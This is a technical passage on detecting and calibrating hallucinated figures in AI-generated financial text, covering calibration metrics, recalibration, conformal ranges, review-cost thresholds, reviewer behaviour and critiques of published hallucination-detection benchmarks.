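Brier = (1 / *n*) Σ (*c*<sub>i</sub> − *o*<sub>i</sub>)².

A lower result is better. In the example, a correct figure with a confidence score of 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum, and an incorrect figure with the same score adds 0.9025. The overall result is 0.164.

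A detector that gave all 100 figures a score of 0.76, the share that were correct, would have an ECE of zero but be useless for choosing which figures to review, since its AUROC would be 0.5. Its Brier score would be 0.182, worse than the overconfident detector's 0.164, because the Brier score also depends on how well the scores separate correct figures from wrong ones.

### Good calibration with poor ranking

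The same split between calibration and ranking appears in real detectors. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six of them on 600 answers that four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) gave to general-knowledge and science questions.

| Detector | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Semantic entropy | 0.083 | 0.527 |
| Entailment model | 0.368 | 0.584 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.372 | 0.638 |
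| Model's rating of its own claims | 0.390 | 0.688 |
| Judge model | 0.392 | 0.510 |
| Retrieval with an entailment model | 0.510 | 0.454 |

Semantic entropy had by far the lowest calibration error, but it ranked answers little better than guessing. Agreement among answers ranked them better but was badly calibrated. When it gave a suspicion score between 0.05 and 0.20, between 39% and 69% of the answers were hallucinated.

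Semantic entropy's low calibration error may mean very little. About 57% of the 600 answers were hallucinated, so a detector that gave every answer a suspicion score of 0.57 would have had an ECE near zero. Cherif also reversed the scores of three detectors, including semantic entropy, because they tended to be higher for correct answers than for hallucinated ones. Knowing to do this required labelled answers. Without the reversal, semantic entropy would have had an AUROC of 0.473. The reversal hurt the retrieval method, since its AUROC of 0.454 afterwards implies 0.546 before.

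Published tests of confidence scores often measure only how well the scores rank outputs. Ou and colleagues list SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy, Deg and BSDetector among the methods evaluated this way, and Guo and colleagues report no calibration test for FinGround's confidence score. A team that adopts one of these scores has to calibrate it on its own figures.

Filtering by uncalibrated confidence scores can make results worse. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5-nano rate about 4,000 sentences from Federal Reserve minutes by whether they favoured tighter or looser monetary policy, then estimated how strongly the ratings followed inflation. The coefficient was 0.0855 with human labels and 0.0477 with the model's ratings. Keeping only the sentences with a stated confidence above 90 lowered the model's coefficient to 0.0261, further from the human result.

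### Turning raw scores into probabilities

Recalibration fits a curve that converts each raw score into a probability. Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, the temperature *T*. With logit(*s*) = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) and σ as its inverse, a score *s* becomes

σ(logit(*s*) / *T*).

A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. With *T* = 2, 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.60 becomes 0.55. No temperature can move a score past 0.5, so this method can't correct a detector that gives 0.95 to figures that are mostly wrong.

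Logistic fitting, or Platt scaling, converts a score *s* to σ(*a* × logit(*s*) + *b*). The constant *b* raises or lowers all the scores together, so a score can cross 0.5.

Without assuming a formula, isotonic regression finds the best-fitting set of steps that never goes down as the score rises. In the table of 100 figures, it would replace 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 with 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50. If the figures scored 0.80 had been right less often than those scored 0.60, it would have merged the two groups and replaced both scores with the share of correct figures in the merged group.

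On those same 100 figures, the new scores have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.158, but the AUROC stays at 0.72 because the order has not changed. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that the AUROC stays the same under any conversion that always gives a higher score a higher probability. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) reports that raising the temperature lowered Gemma-31B's ECE and Brier score on questions about cause and effect but barely changed its AUROC. If a figure from the wrong year scores higher than a correct one, it will still do so after recalibration.

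*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compares the methods on confidence that small models stated in words. It fits the methods on half of the answers and tests them on the other half. The table gives the ECE.

| Model and questions | Raw | Temperature | Logistic | Isotonic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 |
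| Llama 3.2 3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 |

Temperature scaling left large errors in the first three rows, probably because the models got most of those questions wrong and the method could not lower their confidence below 0.5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it did slightly better than logistic fitting.

These studies used very different amounts of labelled data. Afrin and Shihab fitted a temperature on 16 answers, Wang and colleagues used 1,000 per data set, and *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) describes fits on 12,000 and 15,000. A method with one or two adjustable numbers can work with a small sample, while isotonic regression needs more data because it has many steps to estimate. For hallucinated numbers, the number of errors in the sample matters more than the total number of figures. If 2% of figures are wrong, 1,000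 checked figures contain only 20 errors.

Wang and colleagues warn that logistic and isotonic fits can squeeze all the scores into a narrow range around the overall proportion correct. If every fitted score lies between 0.97 and 0.99, the scores give an editor little help in choosing what to check. The researchers prefer temperature scaling because it keeps the scores spread out, but their results don't support that preference. For Qwen2.5-7B's token probabilities, the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.211 after logistic fitting and 0.250 after temperature scaling, the same as scoring everything 0.5.

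The labels can be wrong too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a five-country study of AI-written medical notes, in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the notes and a calibrated automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%. The rates alone do not show which was right, but if the people who label figures overlook errors, the fitted probabilities of error will be too low.

### Why a fit can fail on the next batch

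A calibration fit applies to one detector, one generating model and one kind of document. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes a learned temperature as highly specific to its data set. Afrin and Shihab tested how well fits transfer between tasks, using eight small judge models and eight types of task, including arithmetic, summaries and code. They fitted each method on one task and tested it on another, across 448 combinations. The table shows the average change in the Brier score, where a negative number is an improvement, and the share of combinations in which the fit made the score worse.

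| Method | Labels used for the fit | Change in Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Logistic | 24 from another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic | 24 from another task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature | 24 from another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature | all seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Logistic | 16 from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature | 16 from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

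Sixteen labels from the new task helped more than 24 from an old one. Calibration was still not good, with an average ECE of 0.254, though this estimate is noisy because each task had only 24 test answers. The raw scores were also so poor that almost any adjustment helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with better scores, and a logistic fit from another task worsened its Brier score by 0.052 on average, while 16 labels from the new task improved it by the same amount.

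Calibration can collapse while overall accuracy stays the same, so a team can't rely on accuracy to reveal a failed fit. Afrin and Shihab construct a case in which half the answers score 0.25 and half score 0.75. At first, 25% of the low-scoring answers and 75% of the high-scoring ones are right. Then the two rates swap. Accuracy is 50% both times, but the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.5. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can use unlabelled answers alone to guarantee calibration on new data. A team therefore needs a fresh random sample of checked figures for each new model version, document type or reporting quarter.

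A cut-off chosen on one question set can also perform poorly on another. In Cherif's test, 2.5% of answers were hallucinated on one question set, 74% on another and 93% on the third. Cut-offs chosen on either of the last two had an average F1 of 0.06 on the first, where flagging every answer would score 0.05. On the question sets they were chosen on, they averaged 0.82 and 0.85, below the 0.85 and 0.96 that flagging every answer would score.

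### Conformal prediction for a numerical answer

Conformal prediction produces a range instead of a probability, with a guarantee about how often such ranges contain the true value. A simple version for figures works as follows:

1. Take *N* figures with known true values and calculate each one's relative error, |*y* − *ŷ*| / |*ŷ*|.
2. Choose a miss rate *α*, such as 10%.
3. Sort the errors and take the one in position (*N* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Call it *m*.
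4. For a new figure *ŷ*, give the range from *ŷ*(1 − *m*) to *ŷ*(1 + *m*).

With 99 checked figures and a miss rate of 10%, *m* is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.8%, an answer of $141.3 million becomes a range of $140.2 million to $142.4 million. When the position in step 3 exceeds *N*, the range is infinite, so a finite range at a miss rate of 0.4% requires at least 249 checked figures.

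A new range is guaranteed to contain the true value with probability at least 1 − *α*. According to *From predictions to confidence intervals* (2025), this guarantee holds for any sample size and any model, provided that the checked figures and the new one are exchangeable. *Data-Driven Calibration of Prediction Sets in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines data as exchangeable if their joint probability stays the same in any order, a weaker condition than being independent and identically distributed. In practice, this means the new figure could equally well have been in the checked sample. A new model or an unfamiliar type of filing can break this condition.

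Selecting the figures can also invalidate the guarantee. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) warns against filtering the checked sample by whether the model was right. For the same reason, a guarantee for all figures does not extend to the ones that another check has flagged.

The guarantee also holds only on average. Suppose five-sixths of the figures come from the main statements and the rest from the notes. Coverage could be 98% for the main statements and only 50% for the notes, and still average 90%. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) shows this with questions about inventions and landmarks, where the standard method reached its target over both topics together but not within each. Calibrating each type of figure separately solves this but requires enough labels for every type.

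Conformal ranges work better for estimates than for copied figures, because a copied figure is usually either exact or badly wrong. Suppose 979 of 999 checked figures are exact and 20 are wrong. For 90% coverage, *m* is zero and the range is just the figure. For 99% coverage, *m* is the 11th smallest of the 20 errors, which could easily be 20%. Alder's wrong operating income of $114.7 million would then become a range of $91.8 million to $137.6 million, which is too wide to be useful and still excludes the true $141.3 million.

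Another version returns a set of candidate answers drawn from repeated samples. If the set contains both $141.3 million and $114.7 million, there is good reason to open the source. But the candidates come from a finite number of samples, as *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) points out, so the set misses the true figure if no sample contains it.

### Combining the checks

A figure that fails a lookup under its full key, or a recalculation with the right inputs, should go straight to a reviewer, whatever its confidence score. If the table gives Alder's operating income as $141.3 million, a generated "114.7" needs review even if the model gave it a probability of 0.99 or a judge approved it.

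For the figures that pass or remain undecided, one fitted model can combine the other signals. Logistic regression is a simple choice:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *b*<sub>k</sub>*x*<sub>k</sub>.

Here *p* is the probability that the figure is wrong. The signals *x* might be whether the lookup passed or was undecided, the judge's verdict, the share of repeated answers that agree, the lowest token probability, and the text-recognition program's confidence for a scanned page. The team fits the weights *b* to labelled figures and should test the calibration of *p* on different ones.

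Multiplying the evidence from each check without fitting assumes that the checks make independent errors. Suppose 2% of figures are wrong, and two checks each have 90% recall and a 6% false-alarm rate. A flag from one check multiplies the odds of an error by 0.90 / 0.06 = 15, which raises the probability from 2% to 23%. If the checks were independent, a second flag would raise it to 82%. But if the second check is the same judge with a reworded prompt, its flag may leave the probability near 23%.

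The errors that checks miss can overlap in the same way. Two checks that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1% if their misses were independent, but 10% if they missed the same errors. A misread scan causes this problem because the lookup, the judge and the repeated answers all depend on the same wrong digits. A fitted model can allow for overlap that appears in its training data, but not for a shared failure that doesn't. It helps to choose checks that fail for different reasons. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines misattributed numbers in papers by AI research agents, recommends that benchmark designers add a judge from a different vendor or a deterministic check.

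If the training labels come only from figures that a check flagged, the training data will contain no examples of the errors that every check missed, so people must also verify a random sample of unflagged figures. Inserting errors into the training data provides more examples but distorts the base rate. Suppose half the training figures are wrong but only 2% are wrong in use. A figure that the model scores as 90% likely to be wrong is then only 16% likely to be wrong. Subtracting ln 49, or 3.89, from *b*<sub>0</sub> corrects this if the inserted errors resemble real ones.

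### The review queue when few figures are wrong

Suppose the combined check has 90% recall and a 6% false-alarm rate, and 20 of 1,000 figures are wrong.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Right | 59 | 921 | 980 |
| Total | 77 | 923 | 1,000 |

Precision is 18/77, or about 23%, so roughly three in four flags are false alarms. Internal auditors face the same problem. *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing* (Svanberg, 2025) describes 30 years of research on automated audit systems that raise more exceptions than people can follow up. Svanberg attributes this to the combination of rare faults and systems built mostly from rules.

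If the reviewer corrects all 18 errors, two remain, which is 0.2% of the figures. The chance that a report with 50 figures contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.002)^50 = 9.5%,

compared with 64% if nobody checks anything. This assumes that errors are independent. In practice they often come together, for example when a model reads a whole column as the wrong year. If the remaining errors always came in groups of five within one report, only about 2% of reports would be affected, but each of those would contain five wrong figures.

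### When a figure is worth reviewing

Let *c* be the cost of reviewing a figure, *L* the cost of publishing it wrong, and *p* the probability that it is wrong. Skipping the review has an expected cost of *pL*. Review is therefore worthwhile when *pL* > *c*, or

*p* > *c* / *L*.

If a review costs $2 and a missed error costs $500, a figure is worth reviewing when its probability of error exceeds 0.4%. The flagged figures in the example average 23%, so they qualify. The 923 unflagged figures average 0.22% (2/923), and reviewing them all would cost $1,846 to prevent $1,000 of losses. The threshold should vary with the cost of an error in each figure. If an error in headline revenue would cost $5,000, the threshold for that figure is 0.04%.

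Such low thresholds require good calibration among the figures that look safest, and an average such as ECE is a poor test of that. When 2% of figures are wrong, a detector that assigned every figure a 0% chance of error would have an ECE of only 0.02. A team would need to check about 750 figures from a group and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the group's error rate is below 0.4%.

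Few published checkers come close to that standard. *Beyond fabrication* reports that a conservative checker could certify 23% of claims with a precision above 90%, and recommends having people review the rest, since most of the uncertified claims also turned out to be traceable. This division of work is sensible, but at 90% precision, one certified claim in ten would be wrong, which is 25 times the threshold.

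The formula holds only if the reviewer always catches the error. If the reviewer catches it with probability *h*, the threshold rises to *c* / (*hL*), and more errors reach the reader.

| Errors the reviewer catches | Review threshold | Errors left in 1,000 figures | 50-figure reports with an error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.40% | 2.0 | 9.5% |
| 80% | 0.50% | 5.6 | 24% |
| 60% | 0.67% | 9.2 | 37% |

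*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) varies the same success rate from 60% to 100% in a simulation of checks on American food-assistance payments. Its combined system sends flagged cases to one kind of review, and only unflagged cases remain eligible for ordinary review. Failed corrections did more damage than missed flags because flagged cases were not reviewed again. A newsroom or bank runs the same risk of leaving errors in place if it treats a reviewed figure as settled.

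Reviewers can also spoil correct figures, as Brereton did when he misread Gap's merchandise margin. If this happens with probability *w* and costs as much as a missed error, the threshold becomes

*p* > (*c* / *L* + *w*) / (*h* + *w*).

When *h* is 80% and *w* is only 1%, the review threshold rises to 1.7%, more than four times the original 0.4%. The risk of a bad correction can therefore matter more than the cost of the reviewer's time.

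### How reviewers respond to flags and labels

The success rate *h* depends on what reviewers have come to expect. In *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, an experiment with practising auditors, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) found that auditors were less sceptical about red flags when their tool raised more false alarms. Consistently rewarding scepticism helped, but not when false alarms were frequent. A queue in which three out of four flags are false may therefore lower *h* below the value assumed in the calculation.

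Whether reviewers understand the test also matters. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) describes an experiment with 173 audit practitioners, who read about a test that had raised a possible sign of fraud. Of those told that they had developed the test themselves, 54% asked for more work and took the matter to their boss or to the company's management. Of those told that they had inherited it, 26% did so without a memo on how its developers had built it, and 34% did so with one. Explaining a flag takes little effort, and these results suggest that it makes reviewers somewhat more likely to act on it.

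A second model's approval can be more dangerous than a false alarm. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI system had extracted from science articles. On average, 70% of the answers were right. One group had the full article, another had three relevant paragraphs, and the third had an explanation from what the instructions called "a different AI". The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published averages.

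| Supporting material | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | about 26% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | about 19% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | about 60% | about 2% |

People with the AI explanation were the fastest and missed the most errors. The model had been instructed to justify each answer, so a more critical checker might do less harm. The participants were members of the public rather than specialists, and the differences were mostly in lists and summaries, not in short answers such as a location. Still, the result supports showing reviewers the source cell without a recommendation.

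A "verified" label needs particular caution. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) describes a tool that checks claims in data-driven articles. The tool agreed with the researchers on 44 of 45 sound claims but on only 12 of 29 misleading ones, and it marked most of the other 17 as verified. Its users did slightly better on the misleading claims, agreeing with the researchers on 15. One user stopped using the automatic check for the rest of the session after its first wrong verdict, so some people can trust the same tool too much while others ignore it.

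Readers may also take a high confidence score as proof that someone has checked the answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI systems, one of whom took high confidence to mean that the system had "double-checked" and she would not need to. In their experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels had a small effect. Participants rated the accuracy of answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for answers labeled low-confidence. The effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

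Marking some figures can change how people read the others. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, found signs that people became more likely to believe false claims whose images had no label, perhaps because they assumed the platform would label every false one. An earlier study of headlines found no such effect. Marking unchecked figures as "not checked" is safer than leaving them unmarked.

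General warnings have little effect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews an experiment in which a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how people used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail improved checking in three fields. For Alder, "matches operating income, FY2025, in the income statement" is a better label than "verified", and "no cash-flow statement supplied" is a better warning than "AI can make mistakes".

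A team can test its reviewers by adding a few known errors to the queue and counting how many they correct, as long as it removes any they miss before publication. The count gives an estimate of *h* for the threshold, and repeating the test after a month of false alarms will show whether the reviewers have become less attentive.

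## How well detectors perform on financial text

The review calculations depend on a detector's recall and false-alarm rate. A team without its own test data has to take those rates from published studies, where they depend heavily on how the researchers produced the errors and which correct answers they included.

### How often models get the figures wrong

The number of errors a detector faces depends first on the model that writes the text. Zhang and colleagues measured this for 16 models by hiding figures, one at a time, in the annual reports of 453 companies in the S&P 500. Each model received the tables from management's commentary on the results, the sentence introducing each table, and the sentences on either side of the gap. The prompt also indicated whether the missing figure was a percentage or an amount.

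A restored figure counted as correct if it had the right unit and matched the original after rounding to the coarser of the two precisions. This is lenient, since "$1 billion" would be accepted for Alder's revenue of $1,284.6 million. The table gives the error rates of six of the models.

| Model | All 2,406 figures | Lookup (1,606) | One measure compared (635) | Two measures combined (135) | Several steps (10) |
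|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 17.4% | 5.9% | 2 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 8.2% | 6.0% | 3.7% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.8% | 8.9% | 9.6% | 22.2% | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 30.0% | 28.2% | 27.7% | 46.7% | 9 of 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.0% | 65.3% | 59.1% | 46.7% | 9 of 10 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.4% | 72.9% | 64.3% | 45.9% | 10 of 10 |

A growth rate compares one measure across periods, and a gross margin combines two measures. Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as the calculation gets more complex, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama and Qwen made more errors on lookups than on calculations with two measures. This may be because of how the figures were sorted. Each model classified its own reasoning, and each figure was given the most common classification among the models that restored it correctly. The pattern was much clearer on a separate set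 of 300 figures that people had sorted, where GPT-4.1's error rate rose from 6.1% on lookups to 12.1% on comparisons and 27.3% on calculations with two measures. Both sets have too few calculations with several steps to support firm conclusions about them, since one error in ten is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 2% to 40%.

Claude Sonnet 4's error rates by type work out to about 7.8% overall, not the 4.4% listed in its row. The 17.4% error rate on comparisons may be a misprint, since a rate of about 4% would make the row add up.

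Some of the remaining errors are probably faults in the questions. Zhang and colleagues kept a figure only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all judged that the context was enough to recover it. When they tested this filter on human-labelled figures, 11 of the 287 it kept (3.8%) were not recoverable, close to Claude Sonnet 4's entire error rate. The filter also removed 24 of the 300 recoverable figures, probably including some of the hardest. Gemini 2.5 Pro restored 97.8% of the values correctly, so most of its errors were wrong or missing units.

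FAITH tests how well models generate figures, not how well they detect hallucinated ones. It also requires a model to fill every gap, whereas a model drafting a summary can leave out difficult figures.

There seems to be no published rerun of FAITH on 2026 models. The closest substitute is a study by Zhu and colleagues. The three models it tested rarely miscopied digits but sometimes attached a number to the wrong thing. On questions about one investment manager's position in a stock, at least 87.8% of each model's numbers referred to the right thing. On questions about the combined holding of a manager and its affiliates, the share was between 41.9% and 48.5%. For instance, Claude Opus 5.5 said the Prudential group held 23,240,649 Broadcom shares, but that was the holding of one member, Jennison Associates. The group held 28,526,203. Questions about combined holdings made up 11% of the test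 and produced 44% of the numbers that matched the source but referred to something else.

Part of this is a search problem. In a separate trial, six standard searches found every passage needed for only 57% of the questions. Claude and GPT-6 Astra also declined to give more of the requested values (about 17% and 18%) than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did (3.3%), so DeepSeek's higher error rate partly reflects attempts that the other two might have avoided.

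### PHANTOM: long filings and a clue in the answers

*PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for hallucination detectors. Each case consists of a question, a passage from an SEC filing, and an answer that is either correct or hallucinated. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how the benchmark was built. Ji and colleagues started with passages of about 500 tokens from annual reports, current reports, fund filings and proxy statements. Llama 3.3 70B wrote a correct and a hallucinated answer to each question, and human experts validated a subset. Ji and colleagues then surrounded each passage with other text from real filings to make contexts of 2,000 to 30,000 tokens, with the evidence at the beginning, middle or end. The question and answers stay the same, so a change in a detector's score can be traced to the context's length or the evidence's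 position.

Detection got worse as the contexts grew, but *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)* (Thrift, 2026), a summary on an accounting software company's blog, gives no figures for the decline. It does give some scores for the original short passages. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest F1, 0.916, but it had also written the answers. Qwen3-30B scored 0.882 with reasoning and 0.848 without, and the reasoning version scored higher than every closed commercial model tested. Qwen2.5-7B was only slightly better than guessing. Fine-tuning on PHANTOM's data substantially improved open models, including one with 7 billion parameters.

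Those scores may partly reflect differences in answer length. Chen and colleagues compared 15,443 pairs of answers and found that the hallucinated ones averaged 76.5 words and the correct ones 35.0. No hallucinated answer had fewer than 28 words, while half of the correct answers had 25 or fewer. A rule that flags every answer of 28 words or more, without checking the filings, would therefore catch every hallucination and accept at least half of the correct answers. Its F1 would be at least 0.80, compared with 0.67 for flagging everything.

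If the answers to the short passages have similar lengths, Qwen3-30B's 0.848 is not far above the score achievable with a word count. The gains from fine-tuning are also hard to interpret, because a model trained on these pairs could learn that long answers are usually wrong. A test on answers of equal length would show how much of the improvement remains.

PHANTOM also only partly tests the detection of hallucinated numbers, because about three in ten of its answers contain no digits. Ji and colleagues classified 81.3% of the hallucinations as misrepresentations of the source, 17.9% as unverifiable and 0.8% as contradictions. These categories don't distinguish a wrong year from a wrong scale.

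### Which errors a judge model misses

Chen and colleagues used PHANTOM's questions to find out which kinds of error a prompted judge misses. For each of 454 questions, a model tried to write nine wrong answers, one for each kind of error. A separate verification step confirmed that 3,654 of the 4,085 usable attempts were hallucinations. The judge then labelled all the answers.

| Kind of error | Confirmed errors | Miss rate |
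|---|---:|---:|
| Regulatory | 452 | 5.3% |
| Numerical | 400 | 6.8% |
| Temporal | 441 | 11.1% |
| Name or other entity | 357 | 17.6% |
| Reasoning hallucination | 453 | 23.6% |
| Unsupported inference | 454 | 26.4% |
| Departure from the instructions | 396 | 28.5% |
| Reasoning error | 400 | 38.2% |
| In the style of PHANTOM | 301 | 46.8% |

The judge's 6.8% miss rate for numerical errors is encouraging, and with 400 cases the 95% interval is fairly narrow, at roughly 5% to 10%. But most of these errors were small edits that changed a number in an otherwise correct answer. A margin calculated from the wrong inputs might instead count as a reasoning error, and the judge missed more than one in three of those. The boundaries between the categories are also vague, as the judge classified 66% of the "reasoning hallucinations" as unsupported inferences.

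The paper's results for temporal errors are inconsistent. One table shows that the judge missed 11.1% of them, but another gives the same judge an accuracy of 100%. The two tables are compatible for numerical errors.

Surprisingly, the judge missed more errors when the wrong answer differed more from the right one. For reasoning errors and departures from the instructions, the answers it missed had more changed words than the ones it caught. For three other kinds of error, the missed answers shared less wording with the correct answer or the source. Numerical and temporal errors showed the same tendency, but it was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

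Chen and colleagues measured distance in words, so changing Alder's operating income from $141.3 million to $142 million counts the same as changing it to $900 million. Their result therefore doesn't show that large numerical errors are harder to catch, and it is compatible with that of Guo and colleagues, whose detector FinGround had the most trouble with values close to the truth. A more likely explanation for Chen and colleagues' result is that the judge has no single sentence or cell to compare a rewritten answer with. That would be another reason to check one claim at a time.

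The length of the context made no difference in this study. The miss rate was between 19% and 24% in every quarter of the range. Chen and colleagues compared different questions with contexts of different lengths, while PHANTOM extends the context for the same question, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. PHANTOM's design is better suited to measuring the effect of length because the difficulty of the question doesn't change. Difficulty clearly varied in Chen and colleagues' study, where the judge caught every confirmed error for 80 of the 454 questions and missed every one for four.

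### The rise from 80.2% to 95.6%

Chen and colleagues then rewrote the prompt so that the judge first decides whether an answer is hallucinated and only then assigns a type. Accuracy rose from 80.2% to 95.6%, which they present as their main practical result.

The paper's description of the new detector undermines that claim. The detector's prompt includes the correct answer as well as the question and the source, so its task is mostly to notice that two texts disagree. No deployed detector has the correct answer, and a system that had it could give that answer directly. A fair comparison would give both prompts only the question, the source and the answer under review.

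Accuracy is a misleading measure here because 3,654 of the 4,085 cases were hallucinations, so a program that flagged everything would be right 89.4% of the time. The original judge was a reasonable detector even though its accuracy was only 80.2%. That accuracy implies about 809 mistakes in total, and the judge's miss rates by type add up to about 796 missed hallucinations. The remaining 13 or so mistakes were false alarms, a rate of 3% on the 431 correct answers.

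| | Recall | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagging everything | 100% | 100% | 89.4% |
| Original judge | about 78% | about 3% | 80.2% |
| New judge, with the correct answer | about 96% | at most about 8% | 95.6% |

The new judge made about 181 mistakes. It labelled 3,509 answers as hallucinations, 145 fewer than were confirmed, so at least 145 of the mistakes were misses and at most about 36 were false alarms. It therefore improved by catching more errors, as expected of a judge that can see the correct answer.

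The 431 correct answers are also unusual because they came from failed attempts to generate errors with a model. They may contain odd phrasing or harmless changes that ordinary correct answers lack, so even the original judge's low false-alarm rate might not hold in normal use. Chen and colleagues also designed the new prompt after studying the original judge's mistakes on these cases, then tested it on the same cases. They recommend validation on held-out data next.

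### Errors in Korean customer conversations

PHANTOM's questions stand alone, but a bank's customers usually ask several in a row. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on Korean conversations about finance, where a question such as "and for the second year?" makes sense only after the earlier ones. The test contains 404 faithful answers and 404 hallucinated ones, each with the earlier conversation and ten retrieved passages. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash inserted the errors with small edits, and human annotators reviewed them.

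Half the answers are wrong, so the false-alarm rate can be calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Judge model | F1 | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.860 | 16% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.849 | 21% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 0.823 | 23% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 0.733 | 22% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.732 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.674 | 4% | 88% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.655 | 47% | 9% |

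GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B have almost the same F1, but GPT-4o rejected about a third of the correct answers, while Qwen3-32B missed well over a third of the errors. Llama 3.1 8B flagged nearly every answer, so its F1 is barely above the 0.667 that a detector would get by flagging all of them.

Cho and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 2,624 similar examples and had it explain whether the passages contained an answer. On a harder version of the test, which also asked whether each refusal to answer was justified, it got 89.6% right with the explanations and 82.2% without them. GPT-5 got 85.5%. The training and test documents came from different institutions, which prevents the model from recognising a passage. But GPT-4o inserted the training errors and half the test errors by the same method, so the fine-tuned model had a similar advantage to the small models Tan and colleagues trained.

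Detection rates varied noticeably with the model used to insert the errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 93% of the answers that GPT-4o wrote to deliberately miss the point of the question, but 68% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o tended to change the topic entirely, while Gemini 2.5 Flash used nearby information from the same document, which looked relevant. For most other kinds of error, the gap was at most ten percentage points.

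Qwen3 judges got better at detecting number errors as their size increased from 8 to 32 billion parameters, but they hardly improved at detecting misused financial terms. This is a concern when an amount is correct but has the wrong label.

Unusually, Cho and colleagues also compared their inserted errors with real ones. Human assessors at a deployed Korean financial service flagged 960 of 2,265 answers as faulty. Closer inspection of 434 of these confirmed 224 hallucinations, from which Cho and colleagues estimate that about 22% of all answers were hallucinated. The estimate assumes that the inspected answers were typical of those flagged and that the assessors overlooked no hallucinations. Only 22 of the 224 were classified as number errors. Another 73 contained fabricated details, which may include some figures, and in 65 the system answered although the passages lacked the information.

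In a second comparison, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the same 404 questions without being told to make mistakes. A judge model labelled 282 of the 808 answers as hallucinations, but only 35 involved wrong or irrelevant content. In the other 247, the model had refused a question it could have answered, or answered one it should have refused. A test made entirely of altered numbers would leave out most of these failures.

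### Detecting confident errors on company reports

All these detectors read the source. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested how well signals from the generating model work on financial questions, especially when that model gives the same wrong answer every time. The study used about 6,100 questions from FinQA and 1,138 from TAT-QA, and tested three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Each model answered each question once, then eight more times with random sampling. The first answer counted as confident if all eight later answers agreed with it.

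On FinQA, 15% to 23% of confident answers were wrong, depending on the model. Wang compared token probabilities and P(True) with a probe that used the model's activations, averaged over the whole answer.

| FinQA | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AUROC on confident answers: best of token probability and P(True) | 0.615 | 0.550 | 0.624 |
| AUROC on confident answers: probe | 0.766 | 0.701 | 0.755 |
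| Errors caught by reviewing 20% of all answers: P(True) | 37% | 36% | 32% |
| Errors caught by reviewing 20% of all answers: probe | 45% | 38% | 44% |

The probe was clearly better on confident errors, including sign errors and calculations with the right inputs but a wrong result. Its lead was smaller when the model had used the wrong inputs, such as a figure from another row or year. TAT-QA had too few confident errors to establish a lead.

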